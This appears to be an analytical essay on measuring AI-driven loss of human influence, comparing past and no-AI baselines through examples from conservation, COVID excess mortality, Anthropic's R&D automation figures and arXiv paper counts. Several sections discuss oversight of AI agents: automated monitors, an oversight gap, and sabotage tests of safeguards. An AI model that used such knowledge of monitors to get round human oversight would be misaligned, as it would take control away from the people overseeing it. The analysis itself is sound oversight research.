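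In a statistical model that included all three influences, the preferences of median earners had almost no effect of their own, but those of affluent people had a large effect. The government adopted about 45 per cent of proposals that four in five affluent people supported, and about 18 per cent of those that only one in five supported.

Critics reply that the two income groups usually want the same things, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Omar Bashir, 2015) argued that Gilens and Page's model could find almost no effect for median earners even if they had considerable influence. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. On those, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle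 47 per cent, a much smaller advantage than the headline result implies. But a median earner who gets what she wants because richer people happen to want it too does not have much influence, and Gilens and Page can fairly say that this was their point.

Either way, the study treats two decades as a single period, so it can show that influence was weak but not that it was declining. It supports Duvenaud's claim in the 80,000 Hours interview that people's control over their states is already weak in many ways. But it provides no trend that could be extended to estimate how much influence people would have today without AI.

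Some trends that predate AI increased human influence. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 let millions of Black Americans vote, more people finished secondary school, and the internet let far more people publish. A no-AI baseline that carried forward only the losses would be too low, so it would understate any influence lost to AI.

### Continuation or break

People who worry about gradual disempowerment disagree about whether AI is adding to these older trends or starting something new. The clearest exchange is in the comments on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), a LessWrong post about how humanity might permanently lose all meaningful influence over civilisation. David Manheim objected that "disempowerment" implies losing some control that people have now, and that nobody had said what this control was. He pointed out that even in a liberal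 democracy, a majority cannot reliably make a company turn off a data centre. He added that power was already concentrated and companies already ignored laws, and that so far this had little to do with AI.

David Krueger, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, disagreed. He thought AI had contributed over the previous couple of years, and for longer if the term includes technologies that process information and model people in ways that help turn money into influence. He leans towards seeing gradual disempowerment as a continuation of historical trends, whereas he said Duvenaud would stress that things change once humans become redundant. Manheim replied that unless technology was defined very broadly, the trend was at most a couple of decades old. Krueger roughly agreed, but suggested that algorithmic trading and marketing, which are older, might already count.

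Duvenaud's remarks to 80,000 Hours are closer to a mixture. He calls the process "business as usual" in one sense, because economic and cultural forces already push societies towards outcomes that nobody would endorse. But he also says that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and AI could end that need. On this view, AI would cause a break with the past by removing a limit on forces that already exist.

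The evidence for such a break can only be indirect. Kulveit and colleagues point out that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, as the calculator did with arithmetic, while AI could compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. They also cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes. That comparison is contested. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for resource wealth to promote dictatorship. An oil state also still needs people to staff its army and ministries, so even a clear result would be a weak guide to a state that needs hardly anyone.

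If there is a break from the past, old trends will be a poor guide to the size of the danger. Suppose an indicator fell steadily from 60 in 1980 to 50 in 2020. Extending that trend to 2040 gives 45, which sounds tolerable. But if AI makes most workers redundant during the 2030s and the indicator falls to 20, the forecast will have been 25 points too high.

The same line may still be a good no-AI baseline, because it only has to describe the 2040 that would have followed if the older causes had continued alone. The loss attributable to AI is then the 25 points between the line's 45 and the indicator's actual 20. A break in the trend makes that loss easier to detect. If the line could be wrong by three points either way, the loss due to AI is still between 22 and 28 points. If AI had only slightly steepened the old decline, leaving the indicator at 43 in 2040, the estimate would be two points,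 give or take three, which couldn't show whether AI had any effect.

Trends from the first years of AI could also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which AI gradually takes over tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Shortly before the collapse, wages would look good compared with the past and possibly with a world without AI. A no-AI baseline can show AI's effects so far, but it does not predict later ones.

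The view that disempowerment continues old trends creates a different problem. If Krueger is right that trading and marketing algorithms were already shifting influence, the old trend includes some of the effect that the analyst wants to remove. Suppose these algorithms caused 0.1 points of the annual 0.25-point fall. Extending the full fall for twenty years would then make the AI-free baseline two points too low, but only if the algorithms count as AI.

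### Three worlds without AI

"Without AI" can mean at least three things, and an analyst has to choose between them before estimating anything.

In a world without machine learning, social media would have no learned ranking of posts, advertisers could not use learned models to target people, and banks would assess borrowers with simpler formulas. This world comes closest to the broad definition that Krueger favours, though it would still have trading programs that follow hand-written rules. The comparison suits a historian who wants to know what effects machine learning as a whole has had. This world is also the hardest to reconstruct, because it diverged from ours decades ago and nobody can say with much confidence what the internet, or the politics that developed on it, would have become.

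Freezing AI at its 2022 level keeps the ranked feeds and removes the chatbots and agents that came later. Researchers who measure changes in employment since November 2022 have something like this in mind, and they can use many years of earlier data. But "2022 level" could refer to capability alone or to adoption as well. Businesses were still adopting the systems of 2022, and would have continued even if nobody had built better ones. Freezing adoption too therefore removes more AI from the comparison, and may give a different answer.

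In the third comparison world, AI is as capable as today's, but people use it only as a tool and never let it decide anything. This fits Moon and Boudreaux's concern with who belongs to decisive coalitions. It is also the closest of the three to what a government could legislate, since Kulveit and colleagues propose that regulators require human oversight of critical decisions and limit AI's autonomy in some fields.

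The boundary between AI as a tool and AI as a decision-maker is hard to draw, because an AI that only controls the agenda has already decided something. No country has used AI only as a tool for long enough to provide data. The comparison would also miss much of AI's effect on labour. If AI lets one lawyer do the work of five, four may lose their jobs without any AI making a decision, and they would lose them in the tool-only world too.

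The measured loss of human influence depends heavily on which comparison is used. In an invented example, an indicator of human influence has fallen from 60 in 1995 to 46 now, a loss of 14 points.

| World without AI | Indicator now in that world (N) | Background loss (60 − N) | AI-attributable loss (N − 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine learning | 54 | 6 | 8 |
| AI frozen at its 2022 level | 50 | 10 | 4 |
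| AI as a tool, no decisions | 52 | 8 | 6 |

Three analysts could report that AI had cost people eight, four or six points, and all be right. Provided that the tool-only world keeps the ranking systems of 2022 as they were, the estimates also fit together. Machine learning up to 2022 lowered the indicator from 54 to 50. Later AI, used as a tool, would have raised it to 52. Letting AI make decisions then lowered it to 46. The eight points are the sum of these steps:

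8 = 4 − 2 + 6

A government that knew only the second row of the table would see a loss of four points since 2022 and might try to restrict AI in general. If it also saw the separate steps, it might choose a narrower law that returns the decisions to people while letting them keep their AI tools.

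## The case for reporting both comparisons

A comparison with the past helps to show how much influence people have left, and a comparison with a world without AI shows what AI changed. An organisation that monitors human influence could therefore publish the total loss, the background loss and the loss attributable to AI together, for the same indicator and dates. Hardly anyone has argued for this explicitly, so the best support comes from the arithmetic and from a field that already makes both comparisons.

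Reporting both comparisons lets readers see where the uncertainty lies. An error in the no-AI baseline doesn't affect the total change since the past, so someone who rejects the model behind that baseline can still use the total. If the monitor published only AI's part, a dispute about the model would leave the public without a figure to rely on.

### Scoring a species twice

The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) classifies species by their risk of extinction. The IUCN's Green Status of Species, based on a method that Akçakaya and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures how far a species has recovered and how much conservation has helped.

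Assessors first map where the species lived before people greatly reduced it, usually taking 1750 as the reference year, and divide this range into regions. They then decide whether the species is absent from each region, present, viable (unlikely to die out there) or functional (numerous enough to play its normal part in the ecosystem). These states earn 0, 3, 6 and 9 points by default. The score is the total as a percentage of the maximum:

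score = 100 × (sum of points) ÷ (9 × number of regions)

An invented bird that once lived in four regions shows how this works.

| Situation | Functional | Viable | Present | Absent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical range | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Today | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Today, if nobody had protected it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| In ten years, if protection stops now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 33 |
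| In ten years, with planned protection | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 58 |
| Best achievable within a century | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 75 |

The IUCN names four differences from today's score. Conservation legacy is what past protection achieved, here 50 − 25 = 25 points. Conservation dependence is the 17 points the bird would lose within ten years if protection stopped. Conservation gain is the 8 points that planned work should add, and recovery potential is the 25 points the bird could still regain in the long run.

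Conservation adds to the score, so the equation for human influence needs a negative term. The bird has lost 50 points since the reference year. Without protection it would have lost 75, and protection gave back 25:

50 = 75 − 25

The California condor is a real example. In 1982 only about 22 were left, and in 1987 biologists took the last wild one into captivity. They began releasing captive-bred condors in 1992, and several hundred now live in the wild. The species still occupies only a small part of its old range, so a comparison with the past shows severe depletion. Without the breeding programme it would almost certainly be extinct and score zero, so its entire current score is conservation legacy. An official who saw only the comparison with the past might decide that the programme had failed and cut its budget, while one who saw only the legacy might think the work was finished.

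The Green Status also separates what past conservation achieved from what would happen if conservation stopped. The invented bird's legacy is 25 points but its dependence is only 17, because some gains would last for a while. For the same reason, a monitor advising on a ban on AI would need a forecast of what would happen after the ban, as well as the AI-attributable loss.

Human influence is harder to score. A species has a natural maximum score, for being functional throughout its range, but nobody has defined a maximum for people's influence over an economy. The condor's counterfactual is also unusually easy to estimate, because its survival depended on one programme. For most species, assessors rely on expert judgement and give a range as well as a best estimate. Grace and colleagues still tested the method on 181 species in 2021, so conservationists have published counterfactuals beside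 the historical comparison despite the difficulty of estimating them.

### How much of its research Claude leads

AI research is a useful test case for measuring human influence, because whoever directs it helps shape AI everywhere else. Anthropic has published figures about its own research that use both baselines.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this measure as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successors. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the company examined work records, including Slack messages, and graded the work on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement)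 to AL5 (no human involvement).

Anthropic used its own models for the grading. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" stands for AL4, at which AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. That is less than the word suggests. More than 90 per cent of the work is at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large chunks under close direction, and none of it is at AL5.

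The 26 per cent figure measures AI's activity, so it is much the same against either baseline. Like other adoption figures, it can rise without people losing influence. A researcher who used to run one experiment herself and now directs five may have more influence over what the company learns, even though AI leads a larger share of the work.

Anthropic's figures on supervision come closer to measuring human influence. Mint reports that in August, about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked all their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a human each week. The engineers who assign the work may check much more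 of it. But if people see only 50 cases a week from the monitoring system, their control depends heavily on whether it selects the cases that most need human review.

### What staff say they could do without AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares code output with the past and overall output with a world without AI. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without any AI, on the projects they would have been doing anyway. Respondents had to imagine how much they would have produced without AI.

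Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the gain. Lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and Claude also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. A LessWrong discussion of a model by Thomas Kwa shows why eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much research. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. If coding becomes instantaneous, she can spend all her time on the other work and finish twice as many projects. Any code beyond double the old amount must be going into something less useful.

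Staff estimates have also supported more consequential claims. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this evidence inadequate in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The key survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability available was "less than 50 per cent", so a respondent who thought the chance was 1 per cent gave the same answer as one who thought it was 49 per cent.

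Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR thought that selective follow-up could bias the result, and learned that one of the five never directly gave the lower answer. Its own experiments with software developers also made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

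Its most important objection is to asking whether AI can replace a researcher completely. Even if it can't, AI could do all the coding, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction, and progress might then speed up enormously.

### From faster work to faster progress

Making staff four times as productive speeds up AI progress by less than four times, because research also needs computing power and experiments take time to run. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood disputes this and guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. It says a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about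 eightfold.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Assume that the speed of progress rises with some power *a* of researchers' productivity:

progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^*a*

If a fortyfold gain is needed to double progress, *a* is about 0.19, and staff who are four times as productive speed progress up by 1.3 times. If eightfold is enough, the same staff speed it up by 1.6 times, and if fivefold is enough, by 1.8 times. So even if everyone accepted the staff survey, they could disagree about whether AI had added 30 or 80 per cent to the pace. (The formula is an illustration and does not come from Anthropic or Redwood.)

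Researchers can instead start from the models' test results. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the pace of progress is the number of points the score gains per year. Dividing the recent pace by the earlier one gives a comparison with the past. To turn this into a comparison with a world without AI, researchers have to judge how much of the change in pace AI caused.

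The trend had already steepened at Mythos Preview. In that model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from the AI models of the time. This is plausible, since trends in AI have changed before. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration of 90 per cent to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived.

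In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Anthropic supplied the benchmark scores and also judged what caused the progress.

METR published an outside estimate in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI,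 also with great uncertainty.

METR's central figures allow a rough version of the three-part report. If Anthropic's old pace of progress is 1, its present pace is 2. AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2, so without AI the pace would be 1.2. Anthropic is therefore progressing twice as fast as in the past, but about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2) as fast as it would without AI.

Both parts of the estimate are uncertain. Infobae says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration since then. The blog Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found a speedup of only 1.4 times for models from all developers.

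Outsiders cannot properly check the 80 per cent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. The public can therefore check the change from the past much more easily than the part that AI caused.

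### Why speed is not influence

A laboratory could double its pace while people still chose every goal and understood every result, so even a large acceleration need not involve any loss of human influence. People can also lose influence without any acceleration, if a laboratory progresses at a steady pace but hands the choice of goals to AI.

Anthropic writes that its staff still supply the goals but no longer need to supply the methods. One of its tests suggests that AI may soon be able to choose directions as well. Researchers selected 129 moments at which a person working with Claude had made a wrong choice, then asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model available in November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview in April 2026 beat it 64 per cent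 of the time. Because the test included only moments when the person had chosen wrongly, it does not show that Claude generally has better judgement. It also does not show that people have let Claude make such choices.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen metrics that distinguish the extent of automation, the pace of progress and human oversight. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, which is close to what human influence means inside a laboratory. They are most concerned with the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much people achieve.

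Suppose 100 decisions a month needed human review last year and people properly reviewed 90. This year AI produces so much work that 300 need review, and people properly review 150. They review more than before, but the gap between the reviews needed and the reviews done has grown from 10 to 150. Comparing only the number of reviews with last year's would show an improvement. Faster progress can also widen the gap, because each decision has larger consequences and people have less time to make it.

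Several of the metrics would reveal changes in influence that a measure of speed misses. Companies could record how AI contributes to major decisions, such as which training runs to start, and what AI systems are allowed to do without human approval. They could check how often AI-generated work is defective under different levels of supervision. They could also instruct an AI to sabotage experiments and count how many attempts their safeguards catch.

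Chan and colleagues do not choose a baseline, and the choice would matter for some of their metrics. One metric is spending on computing power as a share of all spending on AI research, which is similar to capital's share of national income. A rising share could mean that AI is replacing researchers. But developers were already buying more computing power to train larger models, so some of the rise would have happened even if AI had done no research. Another metric includes a small no-AI comparison, in which people alone, AI alone and mixed teams attempt the same research tasks. If mixed teams do best, people still contribute something, though Chan and colleagues point out that this reveals little about oversight if the people and the AI work separately.

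### Which number to act on

When a report gives both comparisons, people can quote whichever figure suits them, and anyone who sees only that figure will be misled even though it is true. If an indicator has fallen by ten points and AI caused four of them, a union can cite the full ten-point fall and an AI developer can cite only the four points. METR's estimate can be quoted just as selectively. A critic can say that Anthropic's progress has doubled, and a defender can reply that AI has made it less than twice as fast.

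Publishing only one number would not prevent this, because an interested group could calculate the other using whatever data and model suited it. A better remedy is for a government or company to decide in advance which number triggers which action. For example, a government might restore people's ability to make decisions whenever the indicator falls to 50 or below, whatever the cause. It might also restrict AI in the area concerned if the AI-attributable loss reaches three points, and review other policies if the background loss reaches five. Under these rules, the three invented cases from the beginning would lead to different responses.

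| Case | Present value | Background loss | AI-attributable loss | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 50 | 6 | 4 | Restore human decision-making, restrict AI, review other policies |
| (b) | 50 | 13 | −3 | Restore human decision-making, review other policies |
| (c) | 60 | −5 | 5 | Restrict AI |

A rule based only on the total loss would treat (a) and (b) the same, and a rule based only on AI's part would do nothing in (b). If all three numbers are reported, a developer can cite the three-point gain in (b) to argue against restrictions on AI, but not to stop the government from restoring human decision-making.

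The rule also has to specify how certain the estimate must be. Suppose a company must act once AI has doubled its pace of progress. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration throughout METR's range, it multiplies the pace by 1.2 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. The company would have to act now if the rule requires only that a doubling be plausible, but not if it must be likely. If the legislature doesn't settle this in advance, people will argue about it after the results arrive, when they know which interpretation favours them.

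Anthropic already has a rule of this general kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company appears to have crossed it, based on her own reading of the policy and of her colleagues' findings. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of where it stands.

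Even a precise rule depends on who does the measuring. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's August public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". A company that must slow down or pay for stronger safeguards when a number gets too high has a reason to prefer a low estimate. The rule should therefore also name an independent body to produce the figures and give that body access to the evidence.

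## Can a world without AI be estimated from trends and synthetic controls?

Even an independent body with full access to the evidence would have to estimate the no-AI baseline. It could use a business-as-usual projection, which extends the indicator's past trend, or a synthetic control, which combines data from comparison units, such as other countries, that were not affected by the event being studied. Epidemiologists and economists have made some large errors with these methods, even when studying events that are much easier to isolate than the spread of AI.

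### Extending the old trend

To make a projection, an analyst chooses a pre-period, meaning data from before AI could have had an effect. She fits a trend to it, extends the trend to the present, and subtracts the observed value from the projected one. Suppose an indicator fell steadily from 60 in 2012 to 55 in 2022, or half a point a year. Extending the line by four years gives a no-AI baseline of 53 for 2026. If the observed value that year is 50, the AI-attributable loss is 53 − 50 = 3 points, and the other seven points of the fall since 2012 are background loss.

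This result is right only if the old trend would have continued without AI and nothing else disturbed the indicator after 2022. If a new labour law caused one of the three points of loss, the subtraction would wrongly attribute that point to AI. Pre-period data cannot test either assumption, because both concern later years.

### Expected deaths in Germany and Sweden

The World Health Organization (WHO) used a projection to estimate how many people died because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, describe the method. For countries with monthly records, they usually took 2015 to 2019 as the pre-period. They fitted one curve to the change from year to year and another to the seasons, then extended both through 2020 and 2021 to get the expected number of deaths:

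excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

Excess deaths are a net figure. WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) explains that they include deaths from the virus and from disrupted health care, minus deaths the pandemic prevented. Australia and New Zealand, where lockdowns also suppressed other infections, had fewer deaths than expected. An estimate of lost human influence made this way would also be a net figure. If an indicator matched its no-AI baseline, AI might have had no effect, or it might have taken influence from some people and given as much to others.

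The figure also includes the effects of anything else that happened at the time. Armenia, for example, was at war in 2020, so COVID-19 accounts for only some of its excess deaths that year (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022, *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*).

In May 2022, the WHO estimated that Germany had had 195,000 excess deaths over the two years. This was surprisingly high. Another project, the World Mortality Dataset, had found about 85,000, and according to *Reports of deaths are an exaggeration*, German authorities had counted about 115,500 deaths from COVID-19. The WHO team looked again and lowered its estimate to 122,000. It also revised Sweden's, from 11,300 to 13,400. (*Reports of deaths are an exaggeration* adds that a later WHO dataset puts Germany at 101,505.)

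The German error began when the WHO unnecessarily scaled up Germany's death counts for 2016 to 2018, an adjustment it makes when it thinks a country's records are incomplete. The unscaled figure for 2019 then looked like a sudden drop. The team had modelled the yearly trend with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, which continued the apparent drop into 2020 and 2021. It therefore predicted too few deaths for those years, which made the estimate of excess deaths too high.

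To correct this, the team restored the original records and replaced the spline with a straight line. Because the team made both changes at once, the revision does not show how much the spline alone mattered. But Knutson and colleagues report that with the original records, a spline and a straight line gave similar answers for both countries. So in Sweden, where the WHO had wrongly scaled up the count for 2019 and later years, the revision came almost entirely from restoring the records.

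Ferenci (2023), in *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations*, attributes more of the error to the spline. He fitted one to the original German records and it still turned downwards, because deaths in 2019 were rather low, probably by chance. He had to guess how flexible the WHO's curve was and treated time slightly differently, which may explain why his result differs from the WHO team's.

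Whatever the cause, a small error in the baseline produced a large error in the estimate of excess deaths. Germany records about a million deaths a year, so the 73,000 deaths that the revision removed were less than 4 per cent of all deaths over the two years, but 37 per cent of the original excess. An estimate of lost human influence is just as sensitive to errors in the no-AI baseline. If the true baseline is 53 and the present value is 50, a baseline estimate of 55, also about 4 per cent too high, turns a loss of three points into one of five.

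The WHO's original 95 per cent interval for excess deaths in Germany, 161,000 to 229,000, does not overlap with the revised one, 101,000 to 143,000. The original interval did not show that the estimate could change this much, because such an interval covers only the uncertainty that remains if the data and the type of curve are right. An estimate that AI reduced people's influence by three points, give or take one, may have the same limitation.

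### Which trend to extend

The simplest projection is a flat line at the average of past years. *Excess mortality due to Covid-19* compares this projection of deaths in 2020 with one that extends the past trend, after allowing for changes in the population.

| Expected death rate for 2020 | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 2016–2019 | 2.4% fewer deaths than expected | 3.0% more |
| Trend of 2016–2019, extended | 0.9% more | 8.3% more |

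People had been living longer, so the average of earlier years predicted too many deaths and concealed some of the excess. Using a trend instead nearly tripled the estimated excess in Sweden and changed a deficit into a small excess in Germany. *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic* (Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues, 2022) compares several methods across several countries. The three that allowed for a trend gave similar results in every country, while a plain average gave lower excess deaths in Sweden, Israel and Norway and higher ones in Italy, Poland and the United States. Anyone who blames AI for the whole change in an indicator since an earlier year also assumes that it would otherwise have stayed the same.

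Ferenci tested the methods on simulated deaths, for which he knew the right answer. In each of 1,000 simulations, he generated records for 2000 to 2023, fitted each method to the years up to 2019, and compared its predictions with the remaining years. No method was best in every case. When the underlying trend was straight, the average's squared error was almost 14 times the straight line's. When the trend changed direction, the line did worse than the average. Splines worked well if he kept them fairly stiff, but flexible ones fitted chance fluctuations as well as the trend.

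The straight line also depended heavily on its starting year. Starting earlier gives more data but may include years when the trend was different, while starting later leaves so few points that one unusual year can change the slope.

Labour's share of American GDP shows how much this could matter for human influence. The table below extends straight lines drawn from four starting years to 2022, using the Penn World Table's figures (57.6 per cent in 2022 and 56.8 per cent in 2023). (A statistician would fit a line to all the years in between, but drawing it through two points makes the arithmetic easy to check.)

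| Line drawn from | Yearly change | No-AI baseline for 2023 | AI-attributable loss in 2023 | No-AI baseline for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | −0.07 | 57.5 | 0.7 | 57.0 |
| 2001 | −0.30 | 57.3 | 0.5 | 55.2 |
| 2019 | −0.53 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 53.3 |
| 2020 | −1.50 | 56.1 | −0.7 | 45.6 |

The last line is absurd because it treats the economy's rebound from the pandemic as a permanent trend. It implies that AI kept labour from losing 0.7 points in its first year. But an economist could defend starting in either 1950 or 2001, and by 2030 those two baselines are 1.8 points apart, more than twice the fall in 2023.

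The WHO's critics could see that something was wrong with its estimate for Germany because other people had counted the dead in different ways. Nobody keeps a separate count of influence lost to AI, so a similar mistake in a no-AI baseline could go unnoticed. Ferenci advises plotting the data, the fitted curve and the prediction before trusting any result, which he thinks would probably have exposed the German error.

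### How a synthetic control works

Unlike a projection, a synthetic control can distinguish AI's effect from that of a recession that began at the same time, if the recession also affected the comparison units. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in *The Economic Costs of Conflict* (2003) to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque Country, by comparing it with a weighted average of other Spanish regions.

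The comparison units form the donor pool. Each donor gets a weight, which cannot be negative, and the weights add up to one. In any year, the synthetic value is

synthetic value = (weight of donor 1 × value of donor 1) + (weight of donor 2 × value of donor 2) + ...

The analyst chooses the weights that minimize the total of the squared yearly gaps between this sum and the affected unit's actual value before the event. *A Synthetic Business Cycle Approach to Counterfactual Analysis with Nonstationary Macroeconomic Data* (Shi, Xi and Xie, 2025) sets out this version. The analyst then keeps the weights fixed and applies them to the donors' values after the event.

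In this invented example, the best weights are one half each:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected country | 60 | 58 | 56 | 49 |
| Donor A | 70 | 66 | 62 | 56 |
| Donor B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| Synthetic country | 60 | 58 | 56 | 52 |

The synthetic country matches the real one exactly for three years. In the fourth, it stands at 52 and the real country at 49, so the estimated loss is three points. Extending the country's own trend would have given 54, and an estimated loss of five points. The estimates differ because both donors ended up two points below their own trends, perhaps due to a worldwide recession. The synthetic control method assumes that the affected country would also have fallen two points below its trend without AI, so it does not attribute those two points to AI.

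Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used the method in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010) to study a tobacco control programme that California began after a vote in 1988. Their synthetic California was about one-third Utah, with smaller shares of Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut. The weights also matched California on other influences on smoking, such as cigarette prices. By 2000, annual cigarette sales were about 26 packs per person lower in California than in synthetic California.

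To check whether this gap was unusual, they ran placebo tests, pretending that each of the 38 donor states had introduced the programme instead, building a synthetic version of it, and measuring the gap after 1988. Because some states are harder to match than others, they divided each state's error after 1988 by its error before. California had the largest ratio of all 39 states. If the programme had done nothing and every state had been equally likely to rank first, California's chance of ranking first would have been 1 in 39, or about 2.6 per cent.

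### When the comparison fails

The calculation assumes that the relation between the affected unit and its donors would have stayed the same without the event. The usual justification, as Shi and colleagues explain, is that the same few forces, such as world demand, act on every unit, though more strongly on some than on others. A mixture of donors that responded to these forces as the affected unit did before the event should therefore keep responding as that unit would have without the event.

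A close match in the pre-period can also be a coincidence. If union membership falls in one country because factories close and in another because of a new law, the two declines may match almost perfectly despite being unrelated. Shi and colleagues call this a spurious synthetic control and warn that there is no reason to expect such a match to last. When they reanalysed German reunification and Hong Kong's return to China, their own method and the conventional one both matched the earlier data well but gave different estimates of what would have happened without those events.

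One proposal is to forecast the long-run trend from the affected unit's own history and use donor units only for shorter ups and downs. This seems sensible for indicators of human influence, many of which have drifted for decades. But the result again depends on which trend the analyst extends.

The method also requires that no separate shock affected the unit or its donors. If the affected country in the invented example had also restricted strikes in year 4, its synthetic version would not reflect the new law, and the method would attribute the law's effect to AI. A strike ban in donor A would instead lower the baseline and hide part of AI's effect.

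Finally, the event must not affect the donors. Such an effect is called a spillover. If Californians had driven to Nevada for cheaper cigarettes, Nevada's sales would have risen and synthetic California's sales would have been too high. Abadie and colleagues also left out states that had introduced large tobacco programmes or tax rises of their own.

### The surge in mathematics papers

A preprint from September 2026 applies both methods to a change that may be due to AI. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review. Its mathematics section listed 47,127 papers from January to August 2026, compared with 35,307 in the same months of 2025, a rise of 33.5 per cent. (The section also lists some papers whose main subject is another field.)

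Nee and colleagues fitted a trend of steady percentage growth, adjusted for the time of year, to the months from January 2018 to November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The 2026 count was 36.8 per cent above this trend, and 62.1 per cent above a trend fitted from 2020 instead. Dividing the actual count by 1.368 and 1.621 gives projected baselines of about 34,400 and 29,100 papers. Both are lower than the 2025 count, so the number of mathematics papers was already above its old trend before the surge of 2026. AI may have contributed to that earlier growth, but the projection cannot show how much.

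For the synthetic control, they matched mathematics from 2018 to the end of 2025 to a weighted mixture of 18 other arXiv sections, including astrophysics, condensed matter and computer science. They added a penalty to keep a few sections from getting most of the weight. Astrophysics got the largest share, about 13 per cent. The synthetic mathematics section had 42,113 papers in the first eight months of 2026, and the real one had 11.9 per cent more.

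| Comparison for January–August 2026 | Mathematics papers above baseline |
|---|---|
| Same months of 2025 | 33.5% |
| Trend from 2018 to November 2022 | 36.8% |
| Trend from 2020 to November 2022 | 62.1% |
| Synthetic control | 11.9% |

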